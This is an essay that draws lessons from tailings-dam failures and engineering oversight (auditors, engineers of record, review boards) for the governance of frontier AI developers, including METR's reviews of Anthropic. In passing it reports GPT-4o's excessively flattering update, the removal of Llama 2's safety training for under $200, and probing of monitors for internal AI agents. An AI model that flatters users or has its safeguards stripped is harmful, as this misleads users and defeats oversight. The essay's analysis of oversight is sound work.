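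Having a third party assign auditors more directly prevents developers from shopping for lenient ones. A regulator or an independent board could draw an auditor for each model from a list of qualified firms, with the developer having no say or being allowed to reject only a name or two. The main objection is that an auditor may need deep access to a valuable, secret model that foreign intelligence services would like to steal, and a developer can fairly ask to trust the people it lets in. If auditors rotate, each new one also has to learn how the developer's systems work, and the body that assigns them can come under political or commercial pressure.

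Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign the agencies, but the final law called for a study instead, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never set up such a system. Agencies and issuers had strong reasons to oppose it, and AI developers and their auditors would have similar reasons to oppose having auditors assigned. Assignment looks more practical for repeat tests than for whole audits, because in a repeat test a second team checks only a few specified results and needs much less access.

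Requiring a developer to disclose when it dismisses an auditor is less burdensome, and it leaves the developer free to choose its auditor. American listed companies must already announce a change of financial auditor within four business days and describe any serious disagreements from the previous two years. The departing auditor writes a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account.

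The invented example shows why a record of refusals is valuable. A signed approval looks the same whether or not other signers refused first, so the public needs the record to judge how much the approval means. A strict signer's approval normally reduces the chance that a dam is unsafe from 5% to 0.55%. If another strict signer has already refused, the chance after the approval is about 9%, which is higher than the original 5%. If two have refused, it is 64%.

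A disclosure rule could make every change of auditor look sinister, even when a company has ordinary reasons for it. Developers might become reluctant to seek second opinions, which are often useful. They could also attribute a dismissal to price or an expired contract, much as Vale and TÜV SÜD explained the departure of Potamos. The auditor's own letter would help with this, provided that no confidentiality agreement prevents it. The *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management* offers little guidance here, because it does not oblige operators to disclose confidential commercial or financial information, and an operator could easily claim that its reasons for replacing a reviewer fall under that heading.

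A bigger weakness is that a company can learn the likely result before there is a refusal that it must disclose. The Vale coordinator telephoned in the middle of the study and learned that the dam might fail. A developer could do the same, end the contract before the auditor reached a conclusion, and truthfully report that no auditor had ever turned it down. To prevent this, developers would have to register each audit when it begins, naming the auditor, the model and the criterion, and then publish either the result or the reason there is none. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for much the same reason, since trials that find nothing otherwise tend to go unpublished.

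## The engineer of record

In mining, the engineer of record is responsible for knowing a dam between audits, remembering why it has its present shape, and noticing when construction departs from the plans. The role is needed because an auditor studies the dam for weeks or months, signs a statement and moves on.

### A name and a memory

The engineer of record is responsible for a dam's design and its compliance with applicable rules. The *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management* requires a firm in this role to have experience with comparable dams. It also requires the operator to check that the senior engineer representing the firm has the necessary skills, experience and time. The engineer may delegate work to colleagues but remains accountable for it.

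The engineer of record is easily confused with the designer, the site engineer and the review board. The same firm often serves as both designer and engineer of record. The site engineer must be available at all times, while the engineer of record may work from an office several hours away. The review board cannot include the engineer of record, because its job includes reviewing that engineer's decisions.

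An operator can also appoint one of its own employees as engineer of record. That employee may leave the design to an outside firm but must stay thoroughly familiar with it. A mine could therefore employ its site engineer, engineer of record and accountable executive and still conform to the standard. The role provides continuity and a named engineer, but any independence has to come from elsewhere. *Governance for the safe closure of tailings storage facilities* (Toledo, Gómez and Cádiz, 2026) similarly describes the engineer of record as the one role with an explicit mandate for technical continuity over a dam's whole life.

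The standard gives the engineer some protection against the employer or client. A written agreement must set out the engineer's authority and the operator's obligations to the engineer. Purchasing staff may advise on the appointment but not decide it, presumably because they would be tempted to take the lowest bid.

### The duties in order

The engineer's first task is to prepare the design basis report, which records the assumptions, criteria and operating limits behind the design for every phase of the dam's life. It might state how strong the designers assumed the foundation was, or how far the pond must stay from the wall. Outside reviewers examine the report, and the engineer updates it after any material change. The operator decides what counts as material, subject to local law. This is a sizeable gap, because an operator that defines "material" narrowly enough will seldom need an update.

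Construction never follows the drawings exactly, so an as-built report records what the builders did. It covers materials, test results, photographs and every departure from the design, and both the engineer of record and the site engineer sign it. The investigators at Brumadinho did not have a complete set of these reports and had to reconstruct much of the dam's structure from old plans.

Each year the engineer of record, or a senior independent reviewer, examines the dam's construction and performance. The engineer of record also recommends how often the mine should analyse its monitoring data. The engineer of record and the site engineer both approve the resulting reports.

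Preparing the Deviance Accountability Report is the least familiar of the engineer's duties and perhaps the most cleverly designed. The engineer periodically adds up all the changes made to a dam and assesses their combined effect on its risk. Suppose a dam starts with a factor of safety of 1.5 and ten successive changes each reduce it by 2%. Nobody would stop work over any one change, but together they lower the factor to about 1.23, below even the lower of the usual minimums. The standard doesn't specify how often the engineer must prepare the report. The accountable executive approves it.

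Finally, the operator must have a succession plan for the engineer, and a change of engineer requires a detailed plan for handing over data, knowledge and experience of the construction methods and materials. Experience is the hardest of these to write down, and it is usually what a mine loses when a senior engineer resigns.

### A vacancy at Mount Polley

Engineers of record existed long before the standard, though without an agreed job description. One firm held the role for the Mount Polley dam from 1995 until early 2011, when AMEC, a large engineering company, took over. AMEC's senior engineer on the project was Todd Martin, a leading specialist in tailings dams. He left for a competitor, BGC, at the end of 2012, and other senior team members left around the same time.

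To keep the client, AMEC quickly put together a new team. In spring 2013, Stephen Rice, the most senior engineer still on the project, made Laura Fidel both project manager and engineer of record. Fidel had several years' experience of tailings dams, mostly in site investigation and construction monitoring. She had been a fully licensed engineer for about two years and had never been responsible for a dam's design. Andrew Robertson, an expert witness in the later proceedings (not the Robertson who led the Brumadinho panel), thought a dam this complex needed someone with at least 20 years' experience.

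After the dam failed in August 2014, the province's professional regulator investigated all three engineers. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Determination of the Discipline Committee* (2021) gives the fullest account of what an engineer of record did and failed to do. Fidel held the post for about ten months and visited the dam once, for two days in August 2013. AMEC budgeted for her to make one visit during construction that year, as it had for Martin the year before, and its budget had no line for the work of the engineer of record. But AMEC also set aside 40 hours for a visit by Rice, who never went, so Fidel could have gone again. The experts on both sides agreed that she should have. Undergraduates employed by the mine did most of the daily monitoring, and AMEC's trainee engineers visited about once a month. Fidel also went for months without asking for measurements of the water seeping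 through the dam.

The hearing panel also found that Fidel had sealed the drawings for the dam's ninth raising without the review her profession's rules require, though nobody had identified a fault in them. A Canadian engineer who seals a drawing accepts professional responsibility for it, and may seal someone else's design only after a review about as thorough as the work of preparing it. Martin had led the design but left before AMEC issued it. Fidel had done stability calculations for it, but she had not independently considered several of Martin's most important choices, including the steepness of the slope.

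The third concerned an excavation along the foot of the dam, where contractors dug away soil and rock in October 2013 and left a stretch of 200 to 300 metres unfilled over the winter. Digging there weakens a slope by removing material that helps hold it up. Fidel learned of the excavation that month but did not ask the mine who had authorised it, why, or how deep it would go. This was partly because the mine had been consulting BGC about preparing the ground for later raisings and had not told AMEC.

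Fidel went on leave in February 2014, and AMEC named no successor. According to Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Determination of the Discipline Committee* (2020) in Rice's case, nobody from AMEC more senior than a trainee visited the dam between August 2013 and its collapse a year later.

The two hearing panels disagreed about what an engineer of record's job was. Rice's panel accepted Robertson's description of an engineer responsible for the safety of the whole structure, and found that Rice had acted unprofessionally by giving the role to someone as junior as Fidel. Fidel's panel heard a second expert, who said that the role had varied from mine to mine. The panel concluded that no clear definition had existed in 2013, and dismissed the charge that she had accepted a job she was unqualified for. Procedure probably explains part of the difference, since Rice did not contest the allegations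 and nobody cross-examined the experts in his case. Even so, the same regulator faulted Rice for appointing Fidel but did not fault her for accepting. That seems fair to her, but it also shows how little the title meant when nobody had written down what the role involved. Internal emails suggest that AMEC itself was unsure whether the engineer of record was Fidel or the firm.

Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Mount Polley Investigation Concludes; Three Engineers Disciplined* summarises the outcomes.

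| Engineer | Position | Main findings or admissions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd Martin | Senior engineer, 2011–2012 | Admitted that he failed to record important field observations and failed to recommend drilling into the soil beneath the dam | C$25,000 fine and C$69,000 towards legal costs |
| Stephen Rice | Most senior AMEC engineer on the project, 2013–2014 | Let a junior engineer take the role, failed to review the design properly, and did not ensure adequate monitoring | C$25,000 fine and C$107,500 in legal costs; a two-year suspension if he ever returns to practice |
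| Laura Fidel | Engineer of record, 2013–2014 | Visited too rarely, neglected seepage data, sealed a design without enough review, and did not follow up the excavation | Two-month suspension and three courses |

Fidel's suspension began in March 2022, more than seven years after the failure. By then Martin and Rice had given up their licences. The law at the time of the work capped fines at C$25,000 and gave the regulator no power over engineering firms, so AMEC, which had chosen the engineer and set the budget, faced no discipline. The regulator can now fine individuals up to C$100,000 and firms up to C$250,000.

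### What brought the dam down

None of the discipline cases produced a finding on the cause of the failure. In Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Decision and Order of the Discipline Committee on Penalty and Costs* (2022), the panel stressed that nobody in the case had linked Fidel's conduct to the breach and complained that some press coverage had unfairly done so.

The province and two First Nations set up a separate inquiry into the cause. The Independent Expert Engineering Investigation and Review Panel's *Report on Mount Polley Tailings Storage Facility Breach* (2015) attributed the failure mainly to the design. The original site investigations had missed a continuous layer of silt and clay from an ancient glacial lake under part of the dam. The layer was strong enough under a low dam, but as the dam grew, the load exceeded any it had carried in its geological past. The layer then became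 compressible, its water pressure rose, and it gave way without warning.

The steepness of the outer slope set off the collapse. In the original design, the slope ran two metres horizontally for every metre of height, an angle of about 27 degrees. The mine had built it at 1.3 to one, or about 38 degrees. The expert panel concluded that the gentler slope would have prevented the failure.

More site visits in 2013 would probably not have revealed a buried layer that gave no sign of trouble. The dam's slope is a better test of what an engineer of record can add, because everyone could see it and it had been getting steeper for years. In 2007 the first firm reported an interim slope of 1.4 to one. AMEC later reported 1.3 to one and called it temporary. In 2012 the drawings showed two to one, but the mine built 1.3 to one again, with a much wider crest and without a small supporting bank at the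 foot. In March 2013 Fidel, a colleague and Rice signed a report judging that this work generally matched the "design intent".

The regulator charged Fidel over that sentence, but the hearing panel dismissed the charge. Nobody had defined "design intent", so it could have meant the drawings for that year's raising or the dam's planned final shape. Martin had apparently read the report without objecting. Days later he and a colleague, now at BGC, wrote that the dam was performing in accordance with its design intent.

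A design basis report would have defined the phrase, and a Deviance Accountability Report would have required someone to consider all the temporary slopes together. That might not have saved the dam, because an engineer who added up the changes without knowing about the weak layer could have calculated a comfortable factor of safety and approved the result. A record passed from one engineer to the next is therefore most useful when it includes what nobody has checked. The Independent Expert Engineering Investigation and Review Panel recommended that mines keep a detailed evaluation of every way a dam might fail, including the uncertainties in the geology, in a form that would survive a change of owner or engineer.

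### One firm for the engineering and the audit

Vale cited engineer-of-record practice when it defended TÜV SÜD's double role at Brumadinho and argued that one firm should hold all the information about a dam.

Mount Polley partly supports this. Two firms were competing for the next contract while the mine told them different things, and the firm responsible for the dam did not know why there was a trench at the dam's foot. The tailings standard also allows the engineer of record to do the annual performance review, so the industry accepts some self-assessment.

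The 2012 raising shows why it should not accept more. AMEC designed the raising, judged that the mine had built it as intended, and published that judgement under its own name. The engineers who signed BGC's review had designed the raising while at AMEC, so they were not independent of the work even though they had changed firms. Vale had a good argument for appointing an engineer of record, but only a poor one for letting that engineer sign a declaration that the regulator would take for an outside opinion.

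AI developers could make Vale's argument with more justification, since outsiders usually understand a new model much less well than the people who trained it. The answer is still that the developer's own expert should write down what they know, and someone else should decide whether it is enough.

### Named people at AI developers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer holds the best-known safety post at a developer. The officer oversees the company's safety policy, approves decisions about training and releasing models, and reports serious breaches of the policy to the board. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took over the post in October 2024. OpenAI relies more on a committee. Its Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence on a model and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which decides. Google assigns these decisions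 to internal councils.

In mining terms, the Responsible Scaling Officer is an accountable executive. The post ties the decision to one named person, which is an advantage over a committee whose members can each assume that somebody else looked closely. But the officer covers every model the company makes and may have other large responsibilities, including, in Kaplan's case, the research that makes the models more capable. An engineer of record would work one level below, follow one line of models from version to version, and sign for the facts the executive relies on. Developers certainly employ people who know a model this well, but outsiders generally don't know who they are or what they would be willing to sign.

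### What the post would need

Mount Polley suggests starting with a written agreement that sets out which models the engineer covers, which records the engineer may see, and who has to respond when the engineer raises a concern. The agreement would also commit the developer to pay for the work. AMEC gave Fidel a title without a budget, and a developer could easily do the same by adding "engineer of record" to the duties of someone who already has a full-time job and must wait for computing power to run tests. The developer should also have to pass on relevant advice from other teams and contractors, since the Mount Polley mine withheld such advice.

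The engineer would then need something like a design basis report. Developers already publish parts of one. System cards, the long reports that accompany major releases, describe a model's tests and safeguards, and OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models are supposed to behave. But a system card usually describes a model on the day of release. A design basis report would list the hazards the team considered, the safeguards it relied on for each, and the assumptions its conclusion depends on, such as that the model cannot run for days without supervision or that users cannot retrain it. It should also list what nobody tested. An outside auditor could then challenge particular assumptions instead of starting from scratch.

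Identifying the signed version is the only part of the job that is easier for a model than for a dam. A short digital fingerprint can show whether a file of model weights (the numbers that training produces) has changed by even one digit, which is a more exact check than any engineer can make of a dam. But a developer can change a model's behaviour without changing the weights, through its instructions, its filters or the tools it can use, so the record has to include those as well.

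Small changes add up in models much as they do in dams. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used for most ChatGPT conversations, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering and agreed with users about almost anything. OpenAI later said that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but might have caused the problem in combination. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway because the measurements looked good. A periodic report on cumulative change would have given those testers a place to record their doubts.

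Anthropic once had a rule of this kind. The version of its policy that took effect in October 2024 called for a full reassessment once about six months' worth of further training and other improvements had accumulated, even if no single step was large. Six months is a long time by current standards, but the principle is sound. The developer should not decide alone when the threshold has been reached, for the same reason that a mine operator should not decide alone what is material.

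Succession may be the most urgent requirement, since people in AI change jobs often. OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, its first head of preparedness, to other work in July 2024 and was advertising the post again in December 2025. An agreement could require a developer to name a successor before the engineer leaves and to pause non-urgent releases while the post is empty. It could also apply the Canadian rule on seals, so that a new engineer would take over responsibility for an existing model only after reviewing it about as thoroughly as the original work required.

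### Two releases of one model

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, describes two products built on the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Calling "the model" safe would be meaningless here, because the same weights may be acceptable for a vetted laboratory but not for the general public.

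The engineer would have to sign two statements, each naming the safeguards and the permitted users. The statement for Fable would depend mostly on how well its filters withstand attack, and the one for Mythos on how well Anthropic checks applicants and protects their accounts. But the same engineer should probably be responsible for both. If someone gets around Fable's filters, members of the public gain some of what Anthropic reserved for vetted organisations, and an engineer who had worked only on Fable might not realise how much. Splitting the responsibility would put two engineers at one company in the position AMEC and BGC were in.

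### Four releases in seven weeks

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. It was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently. Each raising of the Mount Polley dam took at least a full construction season, yet the engineers still failed to keep the drawings consistent with the dam.

No engineer could repeat a full review every twelve days, but one could keep a single design basis document for the whole family of models and, for each release, sign a shorter statement of what had changed and which earlier conclusions still held. This would work if the models had a lot in common, but not if a new model was more capable in a way that undermined the old tests. An engineer under pressure from a launch date might be slow to admit that. It would help to have a fixed rule that required a full review, whatever the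 launch date, for any model that scored above a certain level on dangerous tasks or had access to a new kind of tool.

An engineer of record who has to sign off every twelve days must follow the work continuously and will almost certainly be an employee. As releases get faster, the engineer becomes more a part of the development team, and the public has a greater need for a separate outside reviewer.

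### Weights that anyone can alter

Some developers publish their models' weights, which anyone can then download and change. In 2023, researchers at Palisade Research removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. A developer cannot recall the copies or find out what people have done with them. A mining company that sells a tailings dam at least knows who bought it, and the tailings standard requires it to consider whether the buyer can look after the dam.

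An engineer of record could sign for the worst version of an open-weight model that somebody might reasonably make, but could not honestly sign for whatever happens to the weights after release. OpenAI tried something close to this in August 2025, before releasing its gpt-oss models. Its researchers deliberately retrained the larger model to be as useful as possible for biological and cyber attacks, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. The test was demanding and sensible, but attackers' methods improve after the release date, and withdrawing the signature is no use once the weights are public. The engineer would therefore need a wider safety margin than for a model that the developer can still switch off.

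Responsibility for later versions should pass to whoever makes them. European guidance treats a company that modifies a general-purpose model as its new provider if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power that went into the original. This threshold may work for large commercial adaptations, but it will not cover anyone who removes the safeguards for $200.

### Signing without a licence

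A common first objection to an engineer of record for AI is that there is no licensed profession to appoint one from. Licensing gives the public some power to hold an engineer accountable. In British Columbia, it allowed the regulator to examine thousands of documents and obtain an order to cross-examine Rice, even though he had already resigned. Six days after the order, he told the regulator he would not contest the allegations, though he did not admit them. Without the licensing system, the public might never have learned about the single site visit or the missing budget line. An AI developer's employee who signed carelessly would face nothing comparable and might move to another company.

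Licensing did little to prevent the problems at Mount Polley. All three engineers were licensed. The regulator could not fine AMEC itself, and even the maximum fine would have been trivial for a firm of that size. Mining had engineers of record before the profession agreed on a definition of the role, which it did only after the dam failed. In 2016 the regulator published a guideline on the role's duties, and the province began to require an engineer of record for every tailings dam.

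Other industries have attached legal duties to named people without creating a profession. British banks must get a regulator's approval for their most senior managers, keep a written statement of each manager's responsibilities, and take reasonable steps to see that a successor receives the necessary information. AI legislation could do the same for engineers of record. It should specify their duties and minimum experience before anyone takes up the post. Otherwise, an AI engineer accused of accepting a job beyond their ability could argue, as Fidel successfully did, that nobody had written down what the job required.

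Another objection is that no single person understands a whole frontier model. The same is true of a large dam, which involves geology, hydrology, chemistry and construction. Robertson said in evidence that an engineer of record will often meet problems beyond his or her knowledge, and must understand enough to recognise them and call in the right expert. Dam engineers can usually do this because their profession has a long list of the ways dams fail, although that list was not enough at Mount Polley.

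The comparison is weakest here. Nobody can yet explain in detail how a frontier model produces most of its answers, and new models sometimes misbehave in ways nobody had anticipated, so there may be no expert to consult. An AI engineer of record could still sign for the version, the tests and their results, the safeguards in place, and everything that had changed since the last signature, but not for the absence of hazards that nobody has thought to look for. The wording of the sign-off should make this limit clear to anyone who relies on it.

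## Independent review boards and periodic safety reviews

An engineer of record is too close to a dam to be its only judge, because the engineer chose or inherited the assumptions behind it and may have spent years defending them. The mining industry therefore uses two kinds of outside scrutiny. An independent review board follows a dam for its whole life and advises the accountable executive. A dam safety review is a fresh examination every five or ten years, and the same contractor cannot carry out two in a row.

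Brazil had versions of both independent review boards and periodic safety reviews before the Brumadinho dam collapsed. Samarco, the company that ran the Fundão dam, had a review board, and Vale had a panel of eminent specialists. According to CGU, the rules also required a broad safety review of each dam every three years, and one of these reviews produced TÜV SÜD's declaration of June 2018. The outside experts had limited time and saw mostly what the companies showed them.

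### A standing board and a fresh examination

Under the *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management*, the board reviews an operator's comparison of possible sites and methods before a new dam is built, while changing the plan is still cheap. It later reviews the design basis report and the choice of how severe a flood or earthquake the dam must withstand. If the engineer of record decides that an old dam cannot be upgraded to meet the standard's design rules, the board reviews that decision too. For less dangerous dams, one senior independent reviewer may do this work instead of a board.

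A dam safety review covers the dam's technical condition, operation and management. At each review, the operator must check whether the dam's consequence class is still right, since people may have moved into the valley below. If the review puts the dam in a higher class, the operator has three years to finish upgrading it. For the more dangerous existing dams, the accountable executive must also confirm at each review that the design keeps the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

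A board that has followed a dam for fifteen years remembers why the wall was set back, which instruments have never worked properly and what the operator promised last time. It can point out that a "temporary" slope has been there for six years. A new contractor has to learn this from documents, many of which did not exist at Brumadinho.

But people who know a dam well can stop noticing what is strange about it. Vale's own inquiry, which CGU quotes, found that technical staff had come to see departures from the conditions they wanted as normal and no longer saw repairs as urgent. That finding was about Vale's employees and the firms that certified its dams, but a board that returns every year could also get used to problems, especially if it likes and respects the people it advises. A newcomer has no earlier advice to defend and can ask without embarrassment why the slope is so steep.

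The tailings standard requires both an independent review board and periodic safety reviews for the most dangerous dams. This seems right, because a board may miss the same problem for decades, and a new reviewer may spend much of a short contract learning what the board already knows. The two checks are less separate than they look, however, because the new reviewer will rely heavily on records that the operator and its engineers produced.

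### Vale's panel of experts

Vale's panel was well qualified. Its members included André Assis, a specialist in managing geotechnical risk; Fernando Schnaid, who studies how soils and tailings behave; and several foreign experts. One of the foreign experts, Bryan Watts, had helped investigate the collapse at Fundão.

Vale argued in its defence that the panel had approved TÜV SÜD's stability studies and had recommended revisiting them only three years later. CGU checked this against the slides of the panel's conclusions, which Vale had supplied. The panel had visited the dam and heard two presentations, on liquefaction and on taking the dam out of service. The panel noted that the liquefaction presentation had barely shown an adequate factor of safety for the undrained condition, and CGU read this as a warning.

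The wording left Vale some room to present the panel's advice as approval, because "barely adequate" still means adequate. The dam's factor of safety was 1.09, against the usual minimum of 1.3. Scott Olson, another panel member, testified that good practice called for 1.1, slightly above the dam's figure, even after tailings had liquefied. If the panel had written that the dam failed the usual minimum, Vale could hardly have called its advice approval. Olson also said the panel understood that TÜV SÜD was preparing options for decommissioning because the factor was so low. The members may have seen no need for stronger language because someone was apparently already dealing with the problem.

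They certainly had little time to look into it themselves. Assis told CGU that the panel met twice a year, sometimes only once, for two or three days. Vale had more than 150 dams and more than 100 mine pits, and its technical staff chose which topics to present. After each presentation, the panel held an open discussion with Vale's engineers and consultants, then gave advice on general concepts rather than details. Assis described it as a consultative panel that did not review designs or analyse individual dams in depth.

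If the panel met twice a year, for three eight-hour days each time, it would have 48 hours a year, or about 19 minutes for each of 150 dams. In practice it heard about a selection of them. Paulo Abrão, who also sat on the panel, recalled presentations of half an hour to an hour, with no time for detail because the members also had to discuss the material among themselves.

Schnaid distinguished between observing a dam and analysing it. When he visited Brumadinho, he looked for seepage, erosion and drains that were not working, and saw nothing that foreshadowed the collapse. Analysing the dam would have meant studying its geology, how water moved through it, how it was built and everything that had gone wrong during its operation. He had no chance to do that in the few hours available.

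As far as Schnaid could tell, the dam was in perfect repair, but TÜV SÜD's 2018 audit recorded trampled drains and upside-down siphons. Schnaid said he knew dams more as an academic than as a practising engineer, so it is perhaps unfair to expect him to have noticed the problem with the siphons. Vale could still cite a visit of this kind as support for its auditor.

Abrão's position was also awkward, because he had designed the ninth and tenth raisings of the Brumadinho dam and Vale also hired him to assess the drilling accident of June 2018. The tailings standard would now bar him from that dam's review board. A company-wide panel will often include someone who has worked on one of the company's dams, which is a good reason to appoint boards for individual dams.

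The panel did give some inconvenient advice. For example, it objected to Geoconsultoria's method, and Vale asked Geoconsultoria to rebut the objection. A panel that meets once or twice a year is unlikely to learn of such a rebuttal before its next meeting, and by then the operator may already have a signed declaration.

None of the panel members whose testimony CGU quotes said the panel had approved TÜV SÜD's studies. They said they had given limited advice under limited conditions, and Vale described that advice as approval. The experts had left it to Vale to describe their work, though it would be unfair to blame them for how Vale did so.

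### What a board at Fundão needed to know

The Fundão dam failure shows how much can change between review board meetings. Norbert Morgenstern and three colleagues investigated the failure for Samarco and its owners, Vale and BHP, and published their report in 2016. They were asked to find the physical cause without assigning blame, so their report is more useful for understanding what a review board needed to know than for judging how well Samarco's review board did its job.

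The original design used a thick body of sand to hold back slimes, the finest and weakest part of the tailings. For this to work, the sand had to stay drained and the slimes had to stay at least 200 metres from the crest. In 2009, faults in the drains at the base damaged the dam so badly that the engineers had to abandon the original design. The revised design allowed more of the sand to become saturated. In 2011 and 2012, slimes settled much closer to the crest than they should have.

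Engineers then found that a concrete conduit under the left side of the dam was too weak to carry a higher wall. While they dealt with the conduit, Samarco moved that part of the wall back and went on raising it, which put the new sections on top of slimes. Cracks appeared there in August 2014, and Samarco built a supporting bank. The dam liquefied on the same side in November 2015.

Each of these decisions had a practical explanation, and a board that heard about them one at a time might reasonably have accepted them. The danger came from the combination of saturated sand, weak slimes and a growing load. To recognise it, a board would have needed both the drawings showing where the slimes were supposed to be and a record of where they had actually gone. It would also have needed to hear about the new line of the wall before Samarco built on it. An annual meeting is poorly suited to this,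 since an operator can make a temporary change after one meeting and build several metres of dam on it before the next.

In November 2025, the High Court in London held BHP liable for the disaster under Brazilian law. Mrs Justice O'Farrell found that the risk of collapse was foreseeable and that its direct cause was raising the dam when it was unsafe. BHP said it would appeal. If the judge was right, a reviewer with enough time and access to the site's records would have had a fair chance of seeing the danger while Samarco could still stop building.

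### Conditions for a review worth relying on

The Brazilian cases suggest five conditions for independent review. Reviewers need enough time to examine what they are reviewing, and they need the underlying data as well as presentations about it. They should be able to choose some of the questions. Somebody should keep a written record of their advice and of the company's response to each point. The reviewers should also control how the company describes their work, or at least be free to correct that description in public.

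The tailings standard meets some of these better than others. It gives the board specific documents to review, so the operator cannot choose every topic. Operators must publish a summary of the main findings of dam safety reviews and what they have done about them, but only the dates of the review board's reviews. The public can therefore learn that a board met but not what it advised, and an operator could still do what Vale did.

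### METR's work at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit evaluator, has examined Anthropic so often that it has begun to resemble a review board. According to METR's *Updates* and the individual reports, it published at least nine pieces of work on the company between March and November 2026, including evaluations of new models, reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports, and a three-week attempt by a METR employee to find weaknesses in the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. METR's access varied widely across this work.

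In June, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 before its release. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish quickly what the model could not do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved, and METR would have needed harder tasks to find the model's upper limit. With a little extra information from Anthropic, METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

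The evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September relied more on the developer. METR (2026) had ten business days of access and could read the model's reasoning. It ran a few tests, including an open-ended research task and a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. But its main evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. This gave METR far more information than it could have produced in two weeks, but it had to rely on most of the measurements without verifying them.

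In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes called their review relatively lightweight. They had read only Anthropic's internal risk report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, went much deeper. It examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, which could bring dangerous capabilities sooner than anyone has prepared for.

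| Subject of METR's work | Time and evidence | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Ten business days of model access; developer's benchmark scores; one interview | Could review and edit; METR approved the final version |
| Misalignment section of the August risk report, October 2026 | Internal version of the report only | Could veto or redact; did neither |
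| Acceleration of AI research, November 2026 | About eleven weeks; about 15 interviews; extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

### Eleven weeks on one question

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort behind the November assessment at about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October. That is roughly 28 weeks of one person's work on a single question, and Anthropic paid for none of it. Vale's panel spent far less time on each dam.

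METR also saw raw data that developers normally keep private. Anthropic shared measurements from different stages of training, the computing power used in each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts of a future model's performance. However, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Access to internal models changed the conclusion about Anthropic's rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that anyone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. The internal models' scores make that argument very hard to sustain. An evaluator that tested each model only at its release would have had much weaker evidence of the change in rate.

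METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its version of this index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

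Other ways of analysing the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations for the lower number: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, progress without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast.

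The published numbers are compatible with either a small acceleration or a dramatic one, so METR presumably relied a good deal on the evidence it could not publish when it favored a figure around two. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which is somewhat reassuring because people are more believable when the evidence has changed their minds.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

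METR also used its access to compare Anthropic's public and internal writing. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company was less definite in private. Its central estimate was just below two, which it considered more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that a factor above two seemed plausible.

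From the private figures, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times on one of Anthropic's main indicators. It thought "roughly two" was more informative than "less than two". The public wording was technically true, but it hid how close the company was to a number it had itself treated as important. Anthropic could fairly reply that its best guess was below two and that it thought even this guess was probably too high, but it still left the public more certain than its own staff were.

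METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher whose colleagues carried out the assessment, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". It is healthy that she could publicly disagree with METR's more cautious wording.

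No reader of the public risk report could have found the discrepancy. Vale's fortnightly reports to the regulator had a similar one, with a 6 in the internal record and a 0 in the official one, and the regulator discovered it only after people had died. The comparison is limited, because CGU concluded that Vale had committed fraud, while Anthropic voluntarily gave METR the document that exposed the discrepancy. But that disclosure is also the best argument for giving reviewers access to internal documents, because access lets them check a company's public statements against its private ones while there is still time to act.

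### Choosing questions and getting answers

Vale's staff chose the panel's topics. Similarly, an AI developer decides which risks to discuss in its risk report, and how to argue about them, before a reviewer sees it. A good reviewer can still notice what is missing. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions, and its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it.

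At first METR could only criticise that argument, but by November it could offer its own estimate. This shows the benefit of a long relationship, since a contractor who arrived in August would have had to find the weakness in the February report before planning a study to address it.

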